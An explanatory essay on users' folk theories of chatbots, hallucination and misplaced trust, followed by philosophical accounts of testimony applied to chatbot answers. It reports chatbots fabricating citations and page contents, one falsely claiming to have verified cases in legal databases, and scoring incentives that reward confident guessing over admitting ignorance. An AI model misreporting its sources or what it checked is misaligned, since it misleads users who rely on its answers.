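# Folk theories of chatbots and misplaced trust in their answers

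## Folk theories, trust and how a chatbot produces an answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini answer questions in ordinary sentences, but few users know how they produce the answers, so people come up with their own explanations. Some suppose that a chatbot looks answers up, others that it calculates like a neutral machine, and others that it has a mind. Researchers call these explanations folk theories, and study them because what people think a chatbot does can affect how readily they believe it, including when it is wrong.

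Suppose a 14-year-old is writing about her town for a history lesson. She asks a chatbot when the railway arrived and where the date comes from. The chatbot gives an exact date, followed by the title and author of a local history. She assumes the chatbot found the date in that book, and copies both into her essay. But the chatbot didn't run a search, the date is wrong by four years, and the book doesn't exist.

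Her belief that chatbots look things up is a *folk theory*, an informal, often incomplete explanation of how a system works that a non-expert uses to predict what it will do. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses "folk" more widely to describe a style of explanation, so engineers and researchers can hold folk theories too. A particular prediction usually rests on something more specific, a *mental model*, which is a person's internal picture of a system's parts and behaviour. Hers might contain a store of books, a step that finds the right page and a step that copies it out. In that model the book has to exist, because the chatbot could not have come up with the title otherwise. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* points out that such beliefs can shape behaviour even when they are inaccurate.

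The girl also has *epistemic trust* in the chatbot, a readiness to believe something because a source says it. *Trustworthiness* is how far a source deserves epistemic trust on a given kind of question. A chatbot may deserve a lot of it on the boiling point of water and very little on the history of a branch line. *Reliance* is acting on an answer or adopting it, as the girl does when she copies it. *Overtrust* is more trust than the source's reliability and the person's own evidence warrant, and *undertrust* is less. The girl overtrusts the chatbot, and would have done so even if the date had turned out right, because nothing she had seen indicated how well chatbots answer questions about branch lines.

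Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and a person can have one without the other. A student with an essay due in ten minutes might copy a date from a chatbot's answer without believing it, while another might believe the date but leave it out because the teacher has banned chatbots. This makes trust hard to infer from behaviour. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's answer, and sorted the relevant replies into accepting, checking and challenging. "Accepting" meant only that the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer, so the category could include people who had checked it elsewhere. Beliefs about the system can also change while reliance does not. In the experiments of *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), messages that presented chatbots as companions led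 people to credit them with more mental capacities, but people's reliance on them for facts stayed largely the same.

### From training text to an answer

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the first stage of training with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early on, the model fills the gap more or less at random. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, so that likely words such as "right", "around" or "back" get higher probabilities. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text.

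To answer a question, the system repeats two steps. The model computes probabilities for what comes next, and the software picks one candidate and adds it to the text. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

A chatbot does not look up its answers in a table of facts. In *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), OpenAI calls its models "learning machines, not databases", and it says on its help page that they keep no copies of their training text. The second claim is slightly overstated. Lin describes the weights as a lossy, biased compression of the training data, from which a model can sometimes reproduce boilerplate or a famous passage word for word. Most output, though, recombines patterns from many sources. OpenAI also compares ChatGPT to a teacher who has studied a great deal and no longer needs the books, which steers people away from the idea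 of a database by inviting them to imagine a mind instead.

After this first stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on example answers and on human judgements about which of several answers is better. Lin stresses that this feedback changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The feedback does not add a separate layer of politeness, and the model was not neutral before it, because the first-stage training text had its own biases and omissions.

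Many current models can also reason before they answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) teaches these models to produce a long chain of intermediate text, in which they try different strategies and correct mistakes. This helps most when the answer can be worked out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct count, 1. But a model cannot work out the date a railway opened in this way if the training text never contained it. Users also don't always get much reasoning. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested safety at the lowest reasoning settings to reflect "the vast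 majority of usage".

### Why a false answer reads like a true one

Kalai and colleagues also tried something close to the schoolgirl's question. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and got three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title, but none gave the right title or the right year. Plausible falsehoods like these are usually called hallucinations.

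Their explanation starts with an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can be used for this by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of misclassifying statements in this way. (The exact bound subtracts correction terms, which are small for something like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.) A model learns to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can only learn them from text that states them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the result implies that a model after first-stage training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday causes little trouble because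 so many texts repeat it, but a model is more likely to get the opening date of a small-town station wrong, since that date may appear in only one old newspaper.

Later training only partly corrects this by teaching models to output "I don't know" at the right moments. Most tests that developers use to compare models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing a random date therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Human raters add to the pressure to guess because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. The result is a guess at a precise date, and a reader would take that precision as a sign that somebody had looked it up.

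Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can ever be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on every possible input, along with evidence that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, using a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the response "I don't know" for everything else. The girl imagines the chatbot as nearly this kind of system, and her trust would be much more reasonable if her folk theory were true.

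Newer models make fewer errors. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of factual errors was roughly 60% lower than the previous default model's on three sets of prompts chosen to be hard. But even the best models recall obscure facts inconsistently. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on a benchmark of factual recall in economically relevant fields, at 68%. Its other responses were a mixture of wrong answers and abstentions. School history is mostly easier than the material in that benchmark, though local history may not be.

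### When a chatbot does look things up

A chatbot working without tools does not look things up, even when its answer is right. In a quiz for non-experts in *PatchLens* (2026), a chatbot with no search tool gets a fact right. The correct option is that the model generated the answer from patterns in its training and the output happened to match a true fact.

Many chatbots now come with search, however, which makes the theory partly right. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes the steps. ChatGPT may start a search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, or the user can select Search. The system typically rewrites the question as one or more search queries, and after reviewing the first results it may send more specific ones. It adds the retrieved text to the conversation as further input to the model, which then writes its answer from that input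 by the same piece-by-piece prediction as before.

Search puts relevant text in front of the model, but nothing forces the answer to agree with it. This is where the picture of a librarian copying out a page is wrong. A teaching card in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026) warns pupils that what a model generates may not match what an external search finds. OpenAI's help page says that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open them. Search still helps a good deal. With web browsing off, the 2025 model gpt-5-thinking had hallucination rates of 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% on three tests of factual writing, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With browsing on, the rates were 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%, according to *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

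Whether a chatbot searches the web depends on the product and how someone has set it up. OpenAI's *Web search* explains that developers who build a chatbot on one of the company's models have to enable the search tool themselves. In school and university accounts, search depends on the workspace's settings and sometimes on the user's role, according to OpenAI's help pages. *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a version, available in some of these accounts, that searches OpenAI's stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. Two pupils with the same theory about ChatGPT could therefore ask it the same question, one at home and one at school, and only one of them would be right about how it produced the answer.

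It is hard to tell from an answer's wording which of these has happened. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers they analysed invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33% contained an explicit web address, though the saved records may have lost some links that users saw on screen. A chatbot may also be unable to read a page it is asked to consult. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports 221 conversations in which people seeking programming help appeared to assume, perhaps wrongly, that the model had internet access, for instance by pasting in a link. The model typically made up the content it could not read.

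### A false theory and unwarranted trust

The schoolgirl had a false theory of what the chatbot was doing, and she trusted its answer more than she had reason to. Her theory may have caused her excess trust, but either mistake can occur without the other. Correcting a person's theory may therefore not change how much they trust the chatbot, and someone who trusts it about the right amount may still badly misunderstand what it does.

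Consider a boy in the same class who also believes that the chatbot looks everything up. He asks it when Einstein was born. He has compared dozens of its answers about famous people with his textbook, and they matched. His theory is as false as hers, yet his trust is in order, because models seldom err on facts that their training text repeats often and his own checks have given him evidence of it. (False theories can also push trust too low. Someone who has decided that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" may wave away a perfectly good answer.)

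A third pupil is right about both how her chatbot works and how far to trust its answer. She knows that it searches only some of the time and sees that it searched this time. She opens the link and finds the date of the railway's arrival on the county archive's website, so she trusts the answer about as much as the archive deserves.

*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) describes people with the remaining combination, a roughly correct theory and too much trust. The researchers watched 20 people aged 19 to 51, recruited at a university, use the Copilot chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser. Most commonly, participants thought that Copilot runs a web search and summarises the results, which is close to what it does. Yet in most cases seeing citations was enough to satisfy them, and they did not feel the need to open the links.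 One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged a cited page reliable from its web address and its link to the National Health Service. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to offer training in how to talk to people in distress, using a mnemonic that included the word "thyme". The participant had judged the answer correct because it sounded logical, but now began to wonder whether it was true. This participant already knew that Copilot searches the web, so a lesson explaining that would not have taught them anything new.

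## Deciding when trust in another person's word is warranted

Identifying overtrust requires some account of what warrants trust. Philosophers have mostly studied this for one person believing another, under the heading of *testimony*. They use the word for any statement offered as true from which a hearer might learn, including a friend's report that a shop is open as well as a statement in court. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most philosophers agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge but disagree about how and when people learn from it.

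Suppose a traveller arrives in a foreign city and asks a stranger the way to her hotel, and he says it is three blocks down the road. Is she justified in believing him? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses this case against one family of theories, but it is a good test for all of them because the traveller knows next to nothing about the man.

A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel isn't warranted in believing him if she has an undefeated *defeater*, meaning information that removes or weakens a reason to believe something. A defeater can bear on the claim, as when her map shows the hotel in the opposite direction, or on the source, as when the stranger mentions that he arrived in the city an hour ago. Further information can defeat a defeater, so if the map turns out to be thirty years old, she may reasonably go back to believing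 him. The main dispute is over whether a lack of defeaters is enough or she also needs some positive reason to believe him.

### Hume and the record of past reports

Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), holds that a listener needs a positive reason to believe what she is told, and that only experience can supply it. He sees no necessary connection between a report and the fact reported. People believe witnesses because "we are accustomed to find a conformity between" testimony and fact, much as they expect fire where they see smoke.

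How firmly to believe someone's word depends on the record of past cases. Hume subtracts the smaller number of cases from the larger, so a hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one gives a fairly strong assurance. He would lower his confidence when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have a stake in what they say, or speak hesitantly or too forcefully. He also considers how the claim compares with the listener's experience. Hume thinks an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", since nothing in his experience resembled it. The reports were true, so a person can be justified in rejecting a true claim, as well as in accepting a false one.

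Philosophers call this position *reductionism*, because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. The traveller hears the stranger's words, remembers that what people told her was usually right, and infers that the hotel is three blocks away.

Remembering that past reports proved true is a weak basis for trusting new ones. Hume appeals to "our observation of the veracity of human testimony", and C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), asks whose observation this is. If Hume means each person's own, people have checked only a tiny share of the reports they accept, and have never verified even their own date of birth. If he means humanity's, they know about it only because other people have told them, and the argument is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example of this circularity, in which I rely on Bill to confirm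 what Alice said, on Carly to vouch for Bill, and on Alice to vouch for Carly.

Coady also doubts that testimony could have turned out to be generally unreliable. If a community's reports matched the facts no better than chance, neither visitors nor the community's own children could work out what its words meant, so it is hard to see how it could have a language in which to make reports at all. If Coady is right, some connection between testimony and truth comes with having a language, and people did not discover it by checking. This gives the traveller little help, though, since people can share a language even when many of the directions they give are wrong.

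A general figure for the reliability of testimony would not help the traveller much either. People are very good at reporting which music they like and much worse at reporting on politics, and she needs to know how reliable they are when they give directions.

### Reid, Burge and belief by default

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, thought that belief in testimony comes before experience. He describes two complementary instincts in *The Philosophy of Reid* (a later edition of writings that include his 1764 *Inquiry into the Human Mind*). The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth, which Reid thought so strong that even the greatest liars tell a hundred truths for every lie. The principle of credulity is a tendency to believe what other people say.

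Reid argues for the second principle by comparing two predictions. If people learned from experience to believe testimony, children would start out as complete sceptics, and the oldest and shrewdest people would be the most credulous, because they had found the most reasons to believe. If credulity is innate, it should be strongest in childhood and then be limited by experience. Reid thinks that even a superficial look at human life confirms the second prediction. He adds that a child who waited for evidence could never be taught anything. *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller, 2010) restates the principle as a rule, "Accept others' assertions", to which people learn exceptions. Two adults can respond differently to the same statement because they have learned different exceptions.

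*Non-reductionists* follow Reid in holding that a hearer may believe a speaker unless she has reason to doubt the speaker or the claim. A traveller may therefore believe a stranger without knowing anything about him, and a three-year-old may believe his mother when she tells him that the stove is hot. The child's case is awkward for reductionists because he has had little chance to check his mother's reports.

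But a disposition to believe what people say does not by itself justify the beliefs. Reid's principle of veracity is also only that people tend to say what they think, and a sincere stranger can misremember where a hotel is.

Tyler Burge tried to supply the missing justification in his 1993 paper *Content Preservation*. His Acceptance Principle holds that people are entitled to accept anything intelligible that is presented to them as true, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Herbert (2025) explains in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* that such an entitlement can support a belief even if the believer could not state or understand the entitlement. People likewise rely on their eyesight without first establishing that it works.

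*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) reconstructs Burge's argument that we can tell an intelligible statement is a sign of truth without a record of past reports. In this argument, an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because producing one takes a being with beliefs and intentions that responds to reasons. A rational source is in turn a sign of truth, because rational beings have mostly true beliefs and correct their errors.

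An obvious objection to Burge's argument is that lying can be perfectly rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of personal interests, so even a shrewd liar is not fully rational. Unless there is a sign that the stranger has a special motive to lie, the traveller may presume that the stranger's reason is working as it should.

Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason. Something can have a function without usually fulfilling it. A rabbit's danger detector may raise more false alarms than true ones, and hardly any sperm fertilise an egg. Much testimony also depends on what the speaker perceived, and Burge later gave up the claim that perception must be reliable by its nature. Reason might also have the function of reaching the truth without having the function of passing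 it on to others. If Graham is right, the reliability of testimony depends at least partly on contingent facts, which can vary from place to place.

Burge's principle still entitles hearers to believe what they are told when those facts change without their noticing. Suppose the people of this city misdirect tourists for fun. On Burge's view, as Graham describes it, believing people only has to be reliable in normal conditions, such as those in which humans acquire language. The traveller has no reason to think that she has left those conditions, so she is entitled to her false belief until something suggests that she is being tricked.

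### Fricker's demand for a critical hearer

In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) calls the presumptive right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She agrees that it seems hopeless to show that testimony in general is reliable, because every child acquires a language and a picture of the world through simple trust. But she denies that hearers need to show this.

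Fricker attacks the argument that hearers must have a right to trust speakers without independent confirmation that they are trustworthy. Its premises are that people often gain knowledge through testimony and that hearers generally cannot get such confirmation. Fricker rejects the second premise. The traveller needs evidence only about this man on this occasion, not about everyone who has ever spoken. Philosophers call Fricker's position *local reductionism*, and the view that hearers need evidence about testimony in general *global reductionism*.

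For Fricker, such evidence has to show that a speaker is trustworthy about a claim, which means, as a first approximation, that if he were to assert it, it would be true. Knowing that either he won't assert it or it is true is not enough. A traveller who can already see the hotel knows that much about every stranger in the street without having learned anything about them. Trustworthiness has to be a fact about the speaker, such as how well he knows the area and how honest he is, which the hearer can learn about without already having the answer. One way to do this is to check many of the speaker's other statements independently.

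She also requires the hearer to monitor the speaker for signs of untrustworthiness. The monitoring can be unconscious, but the hearer must be such that she would notice and respond to any signs that were there. Herbert illustrates the point with Sanford Goldberg's character Polyanna, who never considers that anyone might be lying or mistaken. Suppose Polyanna asks a stranger where the hotel is, and he answers honestly and correctly. She has no defeater, so on Herbert's reading of Burge she is entitled to believe him and can come to know where the hotel is. Fricker and Goldberg deny that she knows, because she would have believed a giggling drunk just as readily.

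An ordinary traveller would have doubted the drunk, but she may still know too little about the stranger to satisfy Fricker. Several critics think she is plainly justified in believing him anyway, and conclude that local reductionism is too demanding. Tim Kenyon replies that the context can provide the evidence. For instance, people usually know the streets where they live, and this man has no obvious reason to lie. That seems right for most adults, though the traveller probably learned some of these generalisations from other people. Young children have far less evidence of this kind, and in later work Fricker does not require them to have positive reasons.

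### How hearers check, and whether it helps

*Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Dan Sperber and colleagues, suggests that humans do this checking with mental mechanisms "targeted at the risk of being misinformed by others". Some assess the source's competence and honesty. Others compare the content with what the hearer already believes. When a claim conflicts with an existing belief, the hearer may reject the claim or revise the belief, depending partly on the speaker's authority. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still watch the people around them a little, and watch more closely when somebody behaves oddly.

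Even young children are somewhat selective about whose word they trust, and so are less credulous than Reid supposed. In experiments by Melissa Koenig, Paul Harris and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds heard one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. Children who could tell which adult had been accurate tended to prefer that adult's names for unfamiliar objects.

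It is unclear whether adults check what they are told well enough for it to matter. Herbert argues that social norms keep most speakers honest, and that research on detecting deception offers little evidence that monitoring works. An example with invented numbers shows why this is a problem for Fricker.

Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 strangers give correct directions. A traveller who believes all of them is right 95% of the time. A second traveller monitors poorly, accepting 60% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. She believes 570 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, so she is right about 96% of the time, but she rejects 380 correct answers to gain that one percentage point. In a city where only half of the strangers are right, the same monitoring would make her beliefs about 55% correct, compared with 50% for blind trust, so monitoring this weak produces reliable beliefs only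 where blind trust would too.

Herbert concludes that anyone who thinks knowledge requires monitoring must defend that view on grounds other than reliability. This conclusion holds only if hearers are poor at telling true answers from false ones. A traveller who checks a stranger's answer against a good map will do much better than one who studies the stranger's face, and she can catch honest mistakes as well as lies. The psychological evidence is also in dispute, and Sperber and Harris have both argued against pessimism about hearers' abilities.

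### Giving one's word

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think that when a speaker tells someone something, the speaker takes responsibility for its truth and invites the listener's trust. They think that treating the statement as evidence misses this. On their *assurance view*, the speaker's assurance is at least part of what justifies the listener's belief.

Its defenders deny that an assurance is a kind of evidence. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that somebody was there, whether or not that person meant to leave it. An assurance counts in favour of a claim only because the speaker intends it to, and nobody can give one by accident. This fits how people react when testimony goes wrong. A detective who misreads a fingerprint has nobody else to blame, but if the stranger made his answer up, the traveller can complain that he let her down.

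Jennifer Lackey objects by imagining a second tourist who overhears the directions without the stranger noticing. She is as good a judge of testimony as the traveller and knows as much about the stranger. He has given his word only to the traveller, yet it is hard to see how the traveller's belief could be better justified than the eavesdropper's. Assurance explains who may complain if the hotel isn't there, but it doesn't seem to make the directions more likely to be correct.

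Another difficulty is that Hinchman's definition of telling requires the hearer to recognise that the speaker intends her to recognise his intention to give her a reason for belief. Children usually cannot follow such nested intentions until they are five or six, yet they learn a great deal from their parents before then.

### Lackey's schoolteacher

In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey's account focuses on whether a speaker's statements are reliable, regardless of what the speaker believes. She argues against the view that testimony can only transmit knowledge, so that a hearer can learn something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. Supporters of that view compare testimony with memory, since people cannot remember what they never knew.

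As a counterexample, Lackey describes a creationist teacher, whom the encyclopedia names Stella. She has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't believe them. She still tells her fourth-graders that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Stella doesn't know that humans evolved this way, because knowing something requires believing it, but her pupils do seem to come to know it. Her disbelief doesn't make what she teaches less reliable, because she follows the textbooks.

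A defender of transmission could reply that the textbook writers knew, and that their knowledge reached the pupils through Stella. Lackey has another case that blocks this reply. An eye doctor tells a patient, Persia, that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is normally right, but this time the drops have no such effect. Persia ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred. The doctor's warning is a defeater, and Persia has no good reason to dismiss it, so she does not know that there was a badger. Fred hasn't heard about the drops and has good reason to trust her, so Lackey argues that he does know. Here no earlier source had knowledge that could have reached him. The case will not persuade anyone who thinks that Persia did know about the badger and was merely stubborn about the warning.

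On Lackey's view, the stranger's sincerity doesn't determine whether the traveller can learn the way from him. If he believes that the hotel has moved but reads her the directions from an accurate city map, she can learn the way even though he doesn't believe what he is telling her. She can't learn it from him if he sincerely confuses the hotel with another one.

Lackey also asks something of the hearer. Suppose someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens, written in what looks like English, which says that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. She has no defeater, but she also has no idea whether aliens tend to tell the truth, or whether these words mean to them what they mean to her. Believing the notebook would be irrational, so a lack of defeaters is not enough. Lackey therefore requires that the speaker be reliable and that the hearer have enough positive reasons that relying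 on the speaker is not irrational. The traveller can meet this modest demand on the hearer, since she knows a good deal about how people answer such questions. But Lackey leaves it vague how many reasons are enough, and part of the traveller's justification now depends on whether the stranger is in fact reliable, which she cannot see.

### Choosing whom to ask

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig argues that communities need a concept of knowledge because people need to pick out good informants. A good informant is likely enough to be right about the question, can communicate the answer, and has some detectable property that goes with being right. A postal worker's uniform is such a property for a traveller looking for a street. A resident who knows every street but looks hopelessly lost is a poor informant for her, because she has no way to tell that he knows.

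One objection to Craig's account of knowledge is that a thief knows where he hid the jewels but is not a good informant. Craig replies that the concept began with the needs of inquirers and has since widened. His account is also weak as advice on whom to ask, because hearers may misread the signs of a good informant. If the traveller avoids asking people with foreign accents, she may miss those who know the area best. Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, who wrote *Against Gullibility*) calls it *epistemic injustice* when prejudice leads hearers to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves.

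The choice is harder when the informants disagree and the hearer cannot judge the subject for herself, as when two surgeons give a patient opposite advice. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman describes five sources of evidence that a novice can use:

- The arguments that each expert gives. The patient may not be able to assess the medical claims, but she can notice which surgeon answers the other's objections. The risk is that she rewards a skilled debater.
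- Agreement from other experts. Numbers mean little if the others just repeat what a leader tells them, so extra voices count only to the extent that they are at least partly independent.
- Appraisals of the experts by other experts, including degrees and professional accreditation.
- Evidence of interests and biases, such as a payment for each operation.
- Track records.

Hume had already listed the number, character and interests of witnesses as grounds for judging testimony. Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, but it is not obvious how a novice could use it. Someone who cannot judge an expert's present claim presumably could not judge the earlier ones either. Goldman answers that some claims become checkable with time. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will occur, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right.

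### Trust that has stopped asking

All this checking takes attention, and people cannot keep it up for everything they depend on. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), argues that one important kind of trust is relying on something while setting aside the question of whether it is reliable. A climber inspects her rope before she sets off, but halfway up the cliff she puts her weight on it without wondering whether it will hold. People can trust ropes and the ground like this, and they can feel betrayed when the rope or the ground gives way.

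Many philosophers would say that the climber merely relies on her rope, and would reserve "trust" for people, who can have good will towards us or make commitments. Nguyen accepts that this kind of trust exists but denies that it is the only kind. His account describes trust as a state of mind and leaves open when it is warranted. The climber's trust is justified because she has inspected the rope, while Polyanna has the same attitude towards everyone she meets without having done anything to justify it.

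The attitude saves effort, but it also makes mistakes harder to notice. The traveller may have good reason to believe the stranger when he answers, and by the end of the first block she has probably stopped thinking about whether he was right. If the third block ends at a canal with no hotel in sight, she has reason to doubt his directions, and much depends on how quickly she starts to question them again.

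## Deciding when to believe a chatbot

The traveller could have asked a chatbot on her phone instead of the stranger, and it might have told her, in almost the same words, that the hotel is three blocks down the road. But most of the reasons philosophers give for believing the stranger concern what he knows, what he intends or what he can be held responsible for, and it is doubtful that a chatbot knows, intends or can be held responsible for anything.

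### Whether a chatbot's answer is testimony

Freiman argues in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that accepted theories of testimony commonly rule out talking machines as sources of testimony. The usual argument starts from belief. When a student tells a teacher that they are from Vermont, the teacher assumes that the student knows this and is sincere. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that neither assumption carries over to a chatbot. Most accounts of knowledge require belief, and sincerity only makes sense for a speaker who could believe one thing and say another. Chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense, so they can't be knowledgeable or sincere.

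Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that nobody can hold a machine accountable, so its output justifies belief only where people accept responsibility for it. An airline would meet this condition if it promised to honour whatever its chatbot told customers about refunds, but a company that tells users to check the answers themselves probably would not.

Not everyone accepts these arguments. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) take seriously the idea that chatbots can make assertions, although they also find the objections weighty. In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili thinks that the dispute persists because people disagree about what asserting requires, and that a chatbot's output meets some of the proposed definitions better than others.

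*Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) offers an intermediate category, *quasi-testimony*, which allows that a device can assert or testify under some conditions without treating machines and humans as the same. A recorded announcement that the train leaves from platform 4 seems a natural example, since nobody is speaking but passengers reasonably think someone has told them something. Two of the differences between machines and humans that the paper lists have since shrunk. In 2020 machines were not playful or imaginative, and they kept to scripts written for particular settings. A chatbot can write a limerick and then give train times, which makes it easier to forget whatever differences remain.

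A chatbot is also hard to trust in the way people trust an instrument. People believe a thermometer's reading without considering sincerity, because the makers have tested the device and it measures one thing within a known margin of error. A chatbot answers questions about almost anything, and its error rate changes with the topic, the wording and the latest update, so no single margin of error applies. Shun Iizuka, in a paper listed on PhilArchive, finds further problems with the category of instrument-based belief. People don't treat chatbots like instruments either. Petruzella (2026), writing about whether to believe AI systems when they describe their inner states, points out that people already challenge chatbots' answers, accept corrections from them and cite them as sources.

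The label may matter less than all this suggests. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that on a reliabilist view, a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth or intending anything, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. Lackey's creationist teacher is a human parallel, since her pupils can learn about evolution from her although she doesn't believe in it. This seems right, at least about the value of an answer.

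The label still affects the burden of proof. Burge argues that hearers may accept an intelligible statement by default because its intelligibility is a sign of a rational source. A language model also produces intelligible statements, but it is at best unclear whether it is a rational source. Intelligibility alone is therefore not enough reason to believe a chatbot, and the user needs some evidence that it is reliable on the kind of question she is asking.

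### The charge of bullshit

Several writers doubt that a chatbot's output has the right connection to truth. They call it *bullshit*, in the sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined in *On Bullshit*. A liar says what they believe is false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Magnus thinks that everything a chatbot produces, including true statements, is bullshit in this sense. Telling a chatbot to answer truthfully only adds words to the prompt, which shift the probabilities of the words that follow.

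His deeper complaint is that a chatbot models what people say rather than the world itself. A language model trained on everything ever written about chess, including transcripts, commentary and gossip, might play a decent game for a while. But sooner or later it would make an illegal move or reply with an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of a move, which a program built around the board and the rules would not do.

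An experiment with the board game Othello seems to count against this. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on recorded games, and it became good at suggesting legal moves. They also found compelling evidence that it had an internal representation of the board, which nobody had given it. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text contains much more than games, so when a user asks for a move, debates about the history of Othello and essays on Shakespeare's play can also influence the answer. In Magnus's words, any model the chatbot has of the board is only "a virtual model inside its model of all of discourse".

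This reply weakens the complaint. If a chatbot contains a usable model of the board, it represents something besides talk, and the remaining objection is that other material sometimes interferes. That is a question of reliability, and people can measure how often it happens. Later results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the system has only words. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions gold-medal performance at the finals of an international programming contest and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A proof that passes a formal check is correct regardless of what its producer cares about.

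Training can also tie a model's answers to the truth without making the model care about truth. Marchal and colleagues agree that current AI agents are not truth-seeking. Such an agent might run a search to confirm that a citation exists, but only because its training rewarded factual output. Similarly, a quiz show contestant who cares only about the prize money still tries hard to answer correctly because the prize depends on it, so her indifference to truth for its own sake is no reason to distrust her.

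The charge of "bullshit" fits best where this tie is missing, as it was when the chatbot guessed a date for the schoolgirl's railway. It fits the chatbot's answer about Einstein's date of birth poorly, but the two answers look the same to the user, which makes them hard to tell apart.

### Five ways of judging a source

Judging a chatbot's answer is much like judging a stranger's claim online. Magnus therefore asks whether five ordinary ways of judging such claims work for chatbots, and finds that none works as it should. However, his main example used ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and chatbots have since gained web search and links to sources, and make errors less often. His objection about style is as strong as it was, but the other four now hold only in part.

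**Authority.** Readers trust an established reference work more than a disreputable site. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it represents all its training text in the same way. Even when it says it is quoting a source, only differences in the model's weights distinguish that source from the rest of the text. In 2023 a court fined two lawyers for citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not access. A chatbot with search can consult some databases and link to what it finds, so the reader can rely on the authority of the linked page. The objection still applies to answers that have no sources or whose sources don't support them.

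A person who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish fluency in a field's language from the expertise needed to contribute to it, but in humans the two tend to go together, because people pick up some of the substance while learning the language. A language model learns experts' style directly from their writing, so an expert style is not evidence that its answers are sound. Better models still have this problem, because they write wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

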